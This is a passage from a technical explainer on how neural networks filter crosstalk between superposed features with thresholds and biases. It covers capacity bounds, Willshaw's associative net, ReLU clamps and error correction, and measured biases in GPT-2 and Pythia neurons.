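The same calculation works for other equiangular directions, whose overlaps all have the same size μ, the smallest possible for the given n and d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, when n is greater than d + 1, the limit is 1/μ rounded up, then halved and rounded down. When n is much larger than d, μ is close to 1/√d, so the limit is about √d/2.

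For random directions with normally distributed components, they bound the limit that ignores signs. With at least 90% probability, it lies between

½√(d / ln(40n²)) and (3/2)√(5d)

apart from rounding. Both bounds grow roughly with √d, but they are far apart. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, they are 3 and 107.

We can estimate the actual limit from the overlaps. For a typical feature in this example, the four largest positive overlaps add up to about 0.45, and the three most negative ones to about 0.34 in size. The total is about 0.80, and it very probably stays below 1 even for the least favourable of the 10,000 features. With five active features, the total for a typical feature rises to about 1.01. With random directions, a threshold therefore works for every set of four active features here, but not for every set of five.

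No equiangular set of directions exists for these values of n and d, but one would raise the limit to 17. Random directions give a lower limit because the worst set of active features can consist of the few that overlap most with a given feature. Those overlaps are around 0.11, compared with a typical overlap of 0.03.

Extra noise in the scores reduces how much crosstalk the filter can tolerate. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) shows that, with a gain of 1 and a threshold of ½, the filter still works as long as crosstalk and noise together stay below ½.

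### Can better readouts avoid the limit?

The toy autoencoder uses the same direction to store and read a feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, allow the two directions to differ and let both be chosen freely. They still find that classifying every input with at most k active binary features takes a number of dimensions of at least the order of

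(k²/ln k) · ln(n/k)

provided k is less than √n. Random directions need only about k² ln n, up to a constant, so this bound is nearly tight. Doubling the number of active features takes roughly four times as many dimensions.

Their proof starts from the table of overlaps between all n readouts and all n storage directions. These are vectors in d dimensions, so the table has rank at most d. When d is too small, every large enough group of features must contain a pair with a sizeable overlap. A counting argument then shows that some readout has sizeable overlaps with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so their contributions can add up.

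Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid the limit, since neither can reverse the order of two scores.

Compressed sensing methods that search for the active features jointly do much better, recovering every input with at most k active features from a constant multiple of k ln(n/k) dimensions. For this reason, Shi and colleagues argue that a claim about recovery must specify both the inputs and the readout procedure.

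Storing features in some way other than as a sum of directions can also avoid the limit. Li and colleagues describe a code that needs only 2k numbers. Number the features, and store the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the active ones and at least 1 at the others. If features 2 and 5 are active, the polynomial is

(y − 2)²(y − 5)² = y⁴ − 14y³ + 69y² − 140y + 100

and the network stores −14, 69, −140 and 100. To check feature 3, a readout evaluates the polynomial at y = 3. The result is a weighted sum of the stored numbers plus a constant, and it equals 4, so feature 3 is absent. A threshold of ½ works for every feature and every set. However, the coefficients become enormous when there are many features, while the difference between present and absent can remain as small as 1, so a tiny relative error in a coefficient could change the answer.

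### Most inputs allow more active features

The worst sets are rare. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five features from 10,000, and at most 10,000 of these sets consist of the five features that have the largest positive overlaps with some other feature. In a typical set, the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so crosstalk grows with √k instead of k.

This leads to a limit proportional to d/ln n. With random directions of length 1, typical crosstalk is √(k/d), and the largest of n such disturbances is about √(2 ln n) times as big. Keeping even this one below a threshold of ½ requires

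√(k/d) · √(2 ln n) < ½, or k < d/(8 ln n)

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a limit of the same order when each feature is active independently with probability p. They use the bias given earlier, which cancels the average crosstalk and puts the cut-off halfway between the average scores for absent and present. Adding it to the score gives

aᵢ(xᵢ − ½) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)(xⱼ − p)

The left-hand part is −aᵢ/2 for an absent feature and aᵢ/2 for a present one, so the output is correct whenever the remaining crosstalk in the sum is smaller than aᵢ/2. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, limits how often the crosstalk exceeds this level. Adding up the bounds for all n features limits the chance of any error.

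Suppose that the directions have length 1 and form a *tight frame*, which means that they cover all parts of the space evenly. The network then identifies the active features correctly with probability at least 1 − ε if their average number is at most

d · [1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6]

where μ is now the largest overlap in size. If μ is much smaller than 1/ln n, this allows a number of active features of order d/ln n. The general theorem also covers frames that are only nearly tight.

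For networks of moderate size, this guarantee is very conservative. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, it allows an average of only 3.6 active features, even if μ is as small as possible. The largest overlap between random directions is about 0.17, which makes the bound negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them.

A bell-curve calculation better estimates what to expect from random directions at this size. It uses the best threshold for each number of active features and counts both false positives and misses.

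| Active features | Typical crosstalk | Best threshold | Errors per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.00015 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 4.8 |

With ten active features, only about one input in 7,000 has an error, although no choice of biases prevents errors for some sets of five. Performance then worsens gradually, with no sharp limit. These figures assume that the active features are chosen at random. If features with positive overlaps tend to occur together, as in the autoencoders trained on Wikipedia, unfavourable sets may be more or less common than calculated.

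Recovering accurate strengths is much harder than identifying the active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues double the outputs to bring present features back to about 1, which also doubles the crosstalk. For the outputs to be within 0.1 of the truth, crosstalk before doubling must stay below 0.05, compared with 0.5 for identifying active features. Since crosstalk grows with √k, where k is the number of active features, this allows only about a hundredth as many.

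### Thresholds in associative memories

In the 1960s, researchers were already using thresholds against crosstalk in models of associative memory, which stores pairs of patterns and recalls one member of a pair when given the other. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposed alternatives to the hologram as a model of this process. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) analysed one model, the Associative Net, in detail.

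The net is a grid of input lines and output lines with an on-off switch at every crossing. To store a pair of patterns, it turns on the switch wherever an active input line crosses an active output line. The same switch can serve many pairs. During recall, each active input line sends a pulse through its switches that are on, and each output line counts the pulses it receives. An output line fires only if its count equals the number of active input lines.

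For example, with 1,024 lines on each side and ten active lines per pattern, storing about 7,300 pairs turns on half of the switches. Each output line in the recalled pattern then receives all ten pulses, while any other line receives about five on average and all ten with probability 2⁻¹⁰. A threshold of ten therefore recovers the whole pattern plus about one wrong line. In very large nets, this design can store up to 69% of the information the switches could hold in principle.

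Crosstalk in the net comes from previously stored pairs, not from other features that are active at the same time. It can only add pulses, so an intact net never misses a correct line, but a damaged one can. Willshaw calculated the effect of randomly turning off 10% of the active switches in a net with a million lines on each side. The correct lines then receive only 90% of their pulses on average, so the threshold has to fall to 73% of the full count. The net can store only about 370 million pairs, instead of 2 billion, if misses and wrong lines are each kept to about one per recall.

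Willshaw also studied linear models, including one called the Holophone, whose recalled signals were noisy. He concluded that the models that worked well were all nonlinear. Similarly, superposition helps the toy autoencoder only when it has a ReLU.

### Many decisions from one stored vector

Willshaw's criterion concerns the average number of errors. Li and colleagues show that when many decisions depend on the same vector, keeping this average low is a stricter requirement than it may seem.

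In one setup, a layer stores n binary features along random directions, with exactly k of them active, and computes an AND for every pair of features. Each AND adds the two features' scores and compares the sum with a threshold. Without crosstalk, the sum is the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so an obvious threshold is 3/2.

Suppose crosstalk raises one absent feature's score to 0.7. Its sum with any active feature that scores near 1 is then about 1.7, so the AND of the two is wrong. With 1,000 active features, this can cause about 1,000 errors. If it happens on one input in 1,000, the average is about one error per input, even though 99.9% of inputs have none.

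Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions the layer needs under each criterion. The table gives the leading term as a multiple of k ln n, assuming ln k is much smaller than ln n.

| Requirement | Threshold of 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors close to zero | 16 | 4 |
| No errors on almost all inputs | 8 | 2 |

Counting average errors doubles the required width. Keeping the threshold at 3/2 instead of the best value quadruples it. The best threshold is higher than 3/2 because far more pairs have one active feature than two, so false positives have more chances to occur.

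In simulations with 1,024 active features out of about 10¹², and roughly 370,000 dimensions, a layer with its threshold tuned to make all outputs correct made no errors on 3,984 of 4,096 random draws. With the threshold at 3/2, the layer was error-free on only two draws. The researchers could simulate such large layers because they sampled the extreme scores directly instead of constructing every feature's direction.

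An extreme test used 1,024⁶⁴ features. None of the 4,096 draws had errors, but the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per draw. The whole average comes from rare draws with vast numbers of errors.

When the task is only to report which single features are active, the two criteria give the same limit. With the best threshold, the layer needs about

d = 2k(√(ln k) + √(ln(n − k)))²

dimensions. A threshold of ½ needs about 8k ln(n − k), which matches the limit derived above. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, these formulas allow about 21 and 13 active features. They are exact only for very large networks, but they fit the table of errors per input reasonably well. Near the limit, the best threshold agrees with the one derived earlier by counting false positives and misses.

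These results apply to random sets of active features. If someone chooses the set after seeing the directions, crosstalk grows in proportion to k, and the layer again needs on the order of k² ln n dimensions when ln k is much smaller than ln n.

### Binary activations and one ReLU per feature

The theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume that every active feature has strength 1. Their worst-case condition is easy to extend to strengths between some minimum s and 1. The lowest score of a present feature becomes s·aᵢ − Nᵢ(k − 1), so the condition becomes

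Pᵢ(k) + Nᵢ(k − 1) < s·aᵢ

For the 50 features in 25 dimensions, a threshold is then guaranteed to separate three active features from the inactive ones only if every active strength is above 5/7. The strengths must be above 3/7 for two active features and above 1/7 for one. If strengths can be arbitrarily close to zero, as in the toy autoencoder's training data, no bias can detect every active feature and avoid all false positives.

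In the theorems, every feature also has its own readout, with its own ReLU and bias. The pentagon has five ReLUs reading a two-dimensional vector, and the larger example has 10,000 reading a vector of 1,000 numbers. Li and colleagues likewise count only the width of the stored vector and give every AND its own readout unit. A hidden layer with fewer neurons than features cannot assign a separate ReLU to each feature.

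## Does the filter work when there are fewer neurons than features?

A hidden layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features, so it can't give each feature its own ReLU and bias the way the toy autoencoder does. Each neuron adds up signals from many features, and its single bias acts on the sum.

Suppose a neuron receives three features with weight 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. The threshold removes crosstalk below 0.5, but any one of the three features at strength 1 produces the same output of 0.5, so the output doesn't indicate which feature is active. A network can solve this by representing each feature with a different combination of several neurons.

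*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires each feature's score in its networks to be within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every input, before any ReLU acts on it. In the toy autoencoder, by contrast, only the average error after the ReLUs has to be small.

### Eight pairs and six neurons

A small hand-built network shows how neurons with crude thresholds can together give exact answers. It receives one of eight first names and one of eight last names and has to recognize the eight correct pairs.

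The eight pairs are numbered from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary, so pair 3 is 011. The network has six neurons, one for each value of each digit. A neuron's group is the four pairs with that value, so every pair is in three groups. Each neuron receives 1 from every input name that appears in its group and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both the first and last name are in its group and 0 otherwise.

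If both names come from pair 3, all three of that pair's neurons output 1. If the first name comes from pair 3 and the last name from pair 2 (010), two of the neurons still output 1, even though the names don't belong together, because the two pairs' codes agree in two digits. A readout for pair 3 adds the outputs of its three neurons and subtracts 2.5. The matching names give 0.5, and the mismatched names give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0.

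The first threshold produces errors on individual neurons, and the second removes them. This scheme needs only 12 neurons for 64 pairs. But reporting which pair is present still takes one final ReLU per pair, so a network that continues for many layers needs a way to clean up its signals without using a separate ReLU for each pair.

### A clamp made of two ReLUs

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) construct networks whose features stay in superposition from layer to layer. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and has its own small random set of neurons. A neuron's value is the number of active features whose sets include it. A feature's score is the average value of the neurons in its set. The score is at least 1 if the feature is active. If the feature is inactive, the score is small because only a few of its neurons also belong to active features.

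After a layer has processed these values, crosstalk leaves some neurons at 0.1 instead of 0, or at 1.05 instead of 1. Adler and Shavit correct them in two steps:

y = ReLU(x − ¼)

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y)

| Neuron's value x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1 |

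For any x up to ¼, y is zero and the output is exactly 0. For any x from ¾ upward, y is at least ½, so the second ReLU returns zero and the output is exactly 1. The clamp therefore corrects every error of up to ¼.

Between ¼ and ¾, the clamp outputs 2x − ½. Adler and Shavit describe it as sending values below ½ to 0 and all others to 1, but their formula does this only outside that range. Inside it, the clamp doubles a value's distance from ½, so repeating the clamp can bring the value to 0 or 1. For example, 0.4 becomes 0.3, then 0.1, then 0.

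The first step, the usual filter with a negative bias, lowers a correct value of 1 to 0.75. A gain of 4/3 could restore it, but the filter and gain together would turn 1.05 into 1.067, so crosstalk on active neurons would grow with every layer. The second ReLU, which has a positive bias, avoids this by making the response flat for high inputs as well as low ones.

Because the clamp's output is flat at the top, strengths of 0.8 and 1 both become 1. The clamp therefore suits features that are either present or absent, but it would erase most information about strength. When two active features share a neuron and give it a value of 2, the clamp sets that value to 1. Both features still have a score of 1, and absent features that use the neuron receive less crosstalk.

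### Why the clamp acts on neurons and not on features

The layer has only d neurons, so it can't clamp each of the n features' scores with a separate ReLU, although that would be simpler.

Linear steps don't have this problem. One matrix turns d neuron values into n scores, and another turns the n scores into d new neuron values. Adler and Shavit multiply the two matrices in advance into a single d × d matrix, so the running network never computes the n scores. They couldn't combine the matrices this way if there were a ReLU between them, so the ReLU has to come after the scores are compressed back into d neuron values.

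In the next layer, the errors add up because each neuron receives the scores of many features, including small errors from the absent ones. Adler and Shavit analyse this for a layer that only rearranges features, giving each one the neurons previously used for another.

Suppose a layer has 200,000 neurons for 1,000,000 features, with 20 random neurons per feature and two features active. The active features occupy about 40 neurons, or 0.02% of the layer, so the average score of an absent feature is 0.0002. About 100 features share each neuron, which makes its average error 0.02. This is far below the limit of ¼, but errors vary, and about one neuron per input would exceed it. With 300,000 neurons, an error would exceed the limit on roughly one input in 80.

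For r neurons per feature and k active features, the same reasoning gives an average error of

k·r²·n/d²

r has to grow in proportion to ln n to stop any two features from sharing too many neurons by chance. Keeping the error constant then takes on the order of √n·ln n neurons. Adler and Shavit prove that this many neurons are enough to keep the error below ¼ everywhere when at most two features are active.

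### How the clamp keeps errors from building up

Without a filter, the errors in this example would soon be larger than the signal. An average error of 0.02 on the neurons gives every feature an extra score of about 0.02. Each neuron in the next layer adds up about 100 scores, so its error is about 2, and one layer later the error is about 200. A ReLU without a bias wouldn't help, because all these errors are positive.

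A threshold of ¼ with no correction for shrinkage would remove the errors, but it would also lower the signal from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0 over four layers.

The clamp returns exactly 0 or 1, so Adler and Shavit can join any number of these layers without accumulating errors. Their construction uses random sets of neurons and has a small chance of failing, but they can test it on every pair of active inputs and start again if it fails. The finished network therefore has no random errors.

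The same approach can compute ANDs of chosen pairs of features. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, which are connected to both of its inputs. These neurons receive 2 if both inputs are active and 1 if only one is, and a bias of −1 turns this into 1 or 0. As in the name network, some neurons outside the set also output 1, because the inputs' other connections overlap by chance. Averaging over each AND's neurons in the next step reduces the effect of these errors, and a clamp on the compressed result can remove the rest.

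Giving each AND its own set of neurons works when no feature takes part in too many ANDs. For m ANDs, Adler and Shavit put the limit at about m^¼ per feature. Above that limit, chance overlaps become too common, so they give each input feature its own set of neurons instead.

In total, the construction needs on the order of √m·ln m neurons to compute m ANDs. The paper also proves that a network with a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least on the order of √(m·ln m) neurons, so a better design could save little. Storing features without computing anything from them can take far fewer dimensions, on the order of ln m.

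These bounds again assume at most two active features. If up to k features can be active, the number of neurons grows by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·ln n, and k·2ᵏ is already 10,240 when k = 10.

### Error correction with random signs

Hänni and colleagues also put a cleaning step between layers, but they let errors partly cancel before removing them. Their layer takes features whose scores contain errors of up to ε and returns the same features with smaller errors.

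The layer first reads each feature's score and writes it onto about √(d/k) of the d coordinates, chosen at random, with a random sign for each. If one active feature uses a coordinate, the correct value there is 1 or −1. If two active features use it, the correct value is −2, 0 or 2. The layer then rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

The rounding function is a staircase made of ReLUs. The step from 0 to 1 is

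3·[ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)]

which is exactly 0 up to ⅓ and exactly 1 from ⅔ upward. The staircase has four such steps, so it uses eight ReLUs per coordinate. Unlike the clamp, which applies one ReLU after another, it needs only one layer of them.

Because of the random signs, the errors that reach a coordinate are as likely to lower its value as to raise it. Their sum therefore grows with the square root of the number of features that use the coordinate, and rounding removes it as long as it stays below ⅓. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem requires the errors in the incoming scores to satisfy

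ε < d^¼ / (n^½·k^¼)

and it guarantees outgoing errors of about √(k/d).

When only a few features are active, each layer tolerates errors of up to about d^¼/√n and leaves errors of about 1/√d. These are equal when n is about d^1.5. With more features than that, the errors left by one layer would be too large for the next layer to correct, so the construction handles up to about d^1.5 features, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

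### How sparse the features must be

Rounding fails if too many active features meet on one coordinate. Three of them with the same sign give a correct value of 3, but the staircase stops at 2. A given active feature uses a given coordinate with probability 1/√(kd), so the number of coordinates where three meet is at most about

d·(k/√(kd))³ = k^1.5/√d

To keep this number from growing, Hänni and colleagues assume that k is smaller than the cube root of d. Ignoring constants, this allows about 21 active features for 10,000 coordinates and 100 for a million.

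The theorem describes very large networks, and a rough bell-curve estimate suggests that they have to be very large indeed. If crosstalk in the incoming scores has the usual size of √(k/d), the typical error on a coordinate before rounding is

√(n·√k / d^1.5)

With ten active features and 10,000 coordinates, only about 2,200 features would fit if rounding may fail on at most about one coordinate per input, so one neuron per feature would do better. With a million coordinates, the limit is about 1.4 million features. Tolerating more rounding errors would raise both limits.

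Hänni and colleagues alternate these error-correcting layers with layers that compute ANDs, which lets a network carry out many steps of logic. The network's width grows as n^⅔, up to logarithmic factors, and also increases with the number of active features. Without error correction, errors could grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Averaging can replace a threshold

In one kind of AND layer, Hänni and colleagues give every neuron a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are active. But they also prove that a layer with random weights and no biases can compute ANDs.

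A readout can test whether features 1 and 2 are both present by adding the outputs of the neurons on which their weights have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the others. If both features are present, they reinforce each other on the first group and partly cancel on the second, so the total is positive. If either is absent, the two groups have the same average output and the total is close to zero. For a fixed number of active features, the error falls roughly as 1/√d.

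The ReLU is still essential. Without it, a neuron's output would be a sum of its inputs, and the average difference between the groups would be zero even with both features present. But the cut-off stays at zero, and averaging over many neurons reduces the crosstalk instead. A negative bias is therefore not the only way to compute with superposed features.

### A trained network with half as many neurons as features

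The networks described so far in this section were constructed rather than trained. Adler and Shavit mention later work by Adler and others in which small networks, trained in the ordinary way, learned to give each AND its own set of neurons.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLUs of 100 features. For each feature, the network should output the feature's value if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each feature is active 2% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. The neurons have no biases, and a linear decoder turns their outputs into the 100 answers.

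The result depends on the training loss. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 features about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

Each feature in this network has a *codeword*, a set of five to seven neurons that it activates. The weights from a feature to its own neurons are about 0.34, and those to all other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To check that the codewords identify the features, the researchers took the neuron outputs caused by one feature and moved them to the neurons of another. They did this for every pair of features whose codewords were the same size, and the largest output was always the other feature's.

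They then rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight inside the codewords, one weight outside them, and a scale for the decoder.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Designed codewords with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords without reducing overlaps | 1.67 |
| Half the features exact, a constant for the rest | about 26 |
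| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |

Each designed codeword in the table has five neurons, and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The designed codewords do slightly better than the trained ones with three numbers, so which neurons a codeword uses matters little as long as no two codewords share many.

### Lower gain instead of a threshold

When a single feature is active, the network's output for it is about 0.81 times the correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to crosstalk. An active feature also causes errors in the outputs of features that share its neurons, and shrinking all outputs shrinks these errors.

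This is different from the shrinkage that a threshold causes. A network without biases can't have a threshold above zero, because doubling its input doubles its output. An activation of 0.1 gives about 0.08, and weaker activations don't disappear below some cut-off. The ReLUs do keep neurons outside an active feature's codeword silent, because the weights of −0.02 make those neurons' inputs slightly negative. But these weights do nothing when no feature is active, and there is no ReLU after the decoder to remove crosstalk from the answers.

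A calculation for one active feature at strength 1 explains both the slope and the role of the loss. Suppose every feature has the same gain g. With 50 neurons and 100 features, the squared crosstalk that an active feature causes in the other 99 outputs adds up to at least g² on average. This is the earlier limit on overlaps, which also holds when the encoder and decoder differ.

With squared error, the total is at least

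(1 − g)² + g²

The smallest possible value is ½, reached at a gain of ½. Computing half of the features perfectly and ignoring the rest also gives an average of ½, so sharing neurons brings no benefit.

With the fourth power, many small errors cost much less than one large error. If the crosstalk spreads evenly over the 99 outputs, the total is

(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

The error is smallest, at 0.0056, when g = 0.82, which is close to the trained network's slope of 0.81. It is 0.0101 at a gain of 1 and 0.5 when half of the features are ignored. The measured advantage over ignoring half is smaller than these figures imply, at about 28 times, but real inputs often have several active features and the crosstalk isn't perfectly even.

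The network therefore limits the damage from crosstalk with a lower gain and codewords that overlap little, rather than with a negative bias. Its neurons had no trainable biases, so the experiment can't show which method training would produce if both were available.

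## Do networks trained on real data filter crosstalk this way?

A small autoencoder trained on real text uses negative biases to remove crosstalk, but it also makes use of some of it. In language models, researchers have found strongly negative biases in some neurons that rarely fire. These biases may filter crosstalk, but other explanations are possible.

Prieto and colleagues trained the small autoencoder on 10,000 common words from Wikipedia, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. In this model, words that tend to occur together have positive overlaps. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a word's activation is 1 if it occurs there and 0 if it doesn't. The training set had about 1.6 million of these inputs.

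### How crosstalk can help

Suppose two words always occur together and the network has only one dimension for both. It can give them the same direction, with length 1/√2. Each word then has a gain of ½ and an overlap of ½ with the other. When both are present, each score is ½ from the word itself plus ½ from crosstalk, for a correct total of 1. When both are absent, the scores are 0, so the network needs no bias.

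The same thing happens on a larger scale in an autoencoder without a ReLU. Its best solution keeps the d directions along which the data vary most, known as the *principal components*. Prieto and colleagues rearrange the formula for a feature's score in this solution to get

crosstalk on feature i = (1 − a)·xᵢ − remaining error

where xᵢ is the activation measured from its average. If the data vary along no more than d directions, the remaining error is zero. The crosstalk then adds exactly the part of the signal that a gain below 1 leaves out.

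Real text only approximately meets this condition. Words sometimes appear without the words that usually accompany them, and the remaining error then causes false positives. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove these false positives while the network keeps the helpful part of the crosstalk.

### Why weight decay and narrow layers favour it

*Weight decay*, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, pushes the network towards helpful crosstalk. A network that filters crosstalk needs a gain of about 1 for each feature it represents, so its squared direction lengths add up to about n. In the linear solution, they add up to only d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 with filtering and 200 in the linear solution.

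A narrow layer has a similar effect. Prieto and colleagues showed this with 12 synthetic features arranged in a cycle like the months, so that neighbours tended to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder learned the same circular arrangement as the linear one. With six to ten, it placed the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative crosstalk. Six dimensions are just enough for all six pairs to be perpendicular to each other. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

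The word autoencoders changed in much the same way. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots, which show that related words have similar directions but don't measure how much the network depends on their crosstalk.

A more direct test used the names of the months. No two of their directions were perpendicular, yet a readout without a ReLU explained 98% of the variance in their activations. For these words, the network didn't need a threshold to handle the overlaps between them.

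### The case of "Christmas"

If "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its output is 0.2 instead of 1. In real passages, words such as "December" and "Day" raise its score. Crosstalk brought the output closer to 1 in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas".

The same related words also occur in passages without "Christmas", where the negative bias and the ReLU prevent a false positive. But the bias weakens the output when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context, because no related words offset it.

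For example, one bias can do this with a gain of 1 and a threshold of 0.8. These values are chosen to match the output of 0.2, not measured in the network.

| Words in the passage | Score | Output | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Christmas" alone | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Related words worth 0.8, without "Christmas" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Christmas" and the related words | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

The related words cancel the shrinkage that the threshold causes, but only when they are present. A larger gain, the usual remedy in the toy model, would help in every context but would also increase the weights.

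Some related words can raise a score while others lower it. When all twelve months occur in a passage, their contributions to the score of "Christmas" nearly cancel out, so the months alone don't make the network report "Christmas".

The 81% figure may overstate how much information the related words provide. Part of a bias can cancel the average crosstalk found in real passages. A one-word input has no crosstalk to cancel, so the bias makes its output too low. Some of the improvement in real passages may come from restoring this average crosstalk. Comparing real passages with ones whose other words are chosen at random would separate the two effects.

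Rarer words can depend on their context even more. "Beatles" has almost no output of its own, but the network explains more than half of the word's variance in real passages, and crosstalk helps in 81% of the passages that contain it. For "mbar" (millibar), crosstalk from words like "barometric" helped in every validation passage that contained it, but the network can't reconstruct "mbar" in an unusual context.

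Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words need the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout. The remaining 5,405 fell short with either readout, so the network represented about half of the vocabulary poorly.

Filtering and helpful crosstalk therefore coexist in this network, even for the same word. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full mathematical account of when each dominates. They found similar clusters and circles with a different text collection and in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These experiments confirm how the features are arranged but don't test what the biases do.

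### Biases in language-model neurons

Language models apply thresholds mainly in their *feed-forward layers*, where one neuron may serve many features. Researchers don't have a list of a model's true features, so they can't compare each output with its correct value.

The models in the two main studies of these biases use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU returns about −0.16 for an input of −1 and −0.004 for −3, so it never sets a negative input exactly to zero. A negative bias can still weaken crosstalk by moving the neuron to a flatter part of the curve. Crosstalk of 0.1 changes the output by about 0.05 at an input of 0, but by less than 0.01 at −1. A later bias can cancel the constant −0.16 that remains.

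Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, examined seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They searched for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. They found many, but these neurons also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases.

Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations in the data. Each neuron had false positives, but mostly on different phrases. Compound words suit this sharing because only one of them can end at a given position in the text. The pentagon's filter fails when two features active at once are mistaken for a third, and that situation never arises here.

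To find a sign of superposition in the weights, the researchers used a small calculation. They placed n features evenly around a circle in two dimensions, with exactly one active at strength 1, and chose the gain and bias that make every output correct:

gain = 1/(1 − cos(360°/n))

bias = 1 − gain

For five features, this is the pentagon whose neighbours are always silent.

| Features in two dimensions | Length of each direction | Bias |
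|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 1.41 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 1.85 | −2.41 |
| 12 | 2.73 | −6.46 |

As the features become more crowded, the directions get longer and the biases more negative. The researchers therefore multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias. This product stood out in the early layers, where large weights and negative biases tended to occur together. From this and the toy calculation, they suggest that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

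Gurnee and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the link is indirect. Their calculation gives every feature its own ReLU, but the models probably have more features than neurons. They expect a similar cleaning mechanism in that case, though they say that something other than superposition could explain the weights.

The product is also an imperfect measure of the threshold. If a ReLU neuron's weights and bias both double, it fires on the same inputs, but the product quadruples. Dividing the bias by the length of the weight vector would show more directly how strong an input must be to activate the neuron.

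### Neurons that fire rarely

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that reappear when GPT-2 is retrained from a different random starting point. They ran 100 million tokens of text (words or parts of words) through models trained from five starting points and looked for pairs of neurons that were active on the same inputs. They called a neuron *universal* if its correlation with its best match in each of the other models, averaged across those models, exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed this test.

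Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons tend to have:

| Property | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| Input and output weights | Large |
| Input bias | Strongly negative |
| Average input to GELU | Strongly negative |
| Share of tokens with a positive input | Low |
| Distribution of inputs | Mostly negative, with occasional large positive values |

The pattern also appeared in a small GPT-2 model, where 4.2% of neurons were universal, and in Pythia-160M, where about 1.3% were. The other neurons' inputs typically followed a bell curve.

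One would expect these properties from a neuron that uses a threshold to detect a single rare feature. Many universal neurons did have clear meanings. Some responded to a particular word, others to a letter of the alphabet or to medical text.

However, the measurements do not show that crosstalk caused the negative biases. Whatever its cause, a more negative bias lowers a neuron's average input and makes the neuron fire less often. Rare firing is therefore not independent evidence that the biases filter crosstalk. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with a mean two standard deviations below zero, the input is positive only 2.3% of the time.

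The bias in this study is also not always a single learned constant. A normalization step before each feed-forward layer rescales the input and adds a learned offset. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) merged the effect of this offset into the bias before analysing the weights:

effective bias = neuron's own bias + (input weights · normalization offset)

This makes sense for predicting when the neuron fires, but it means that a strongly negative value may come largely from the normalization step.

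The two studies associate negative biases with different kinds of neurons. In the 2023 study, negative biases were part of the evidence for superposition in early layers, where neurons respond to many unrelated phrases. In the 2024 study, they were typical of neurons that often seem to respond to only one thing. Both findings could be true, since a neuron that detects a single feature still reads it from an input in which many features overlap. But the sign of a bias alone can't show how many features a neuron responds to.

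Early layers also contain many neurons that do the opposite of filtering. In the 2024 study, neurons with very high firing rates were mostly in the first quarter of the network, and almost all of them had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. The researchers say they do not fully understand this result.

### Later measurements

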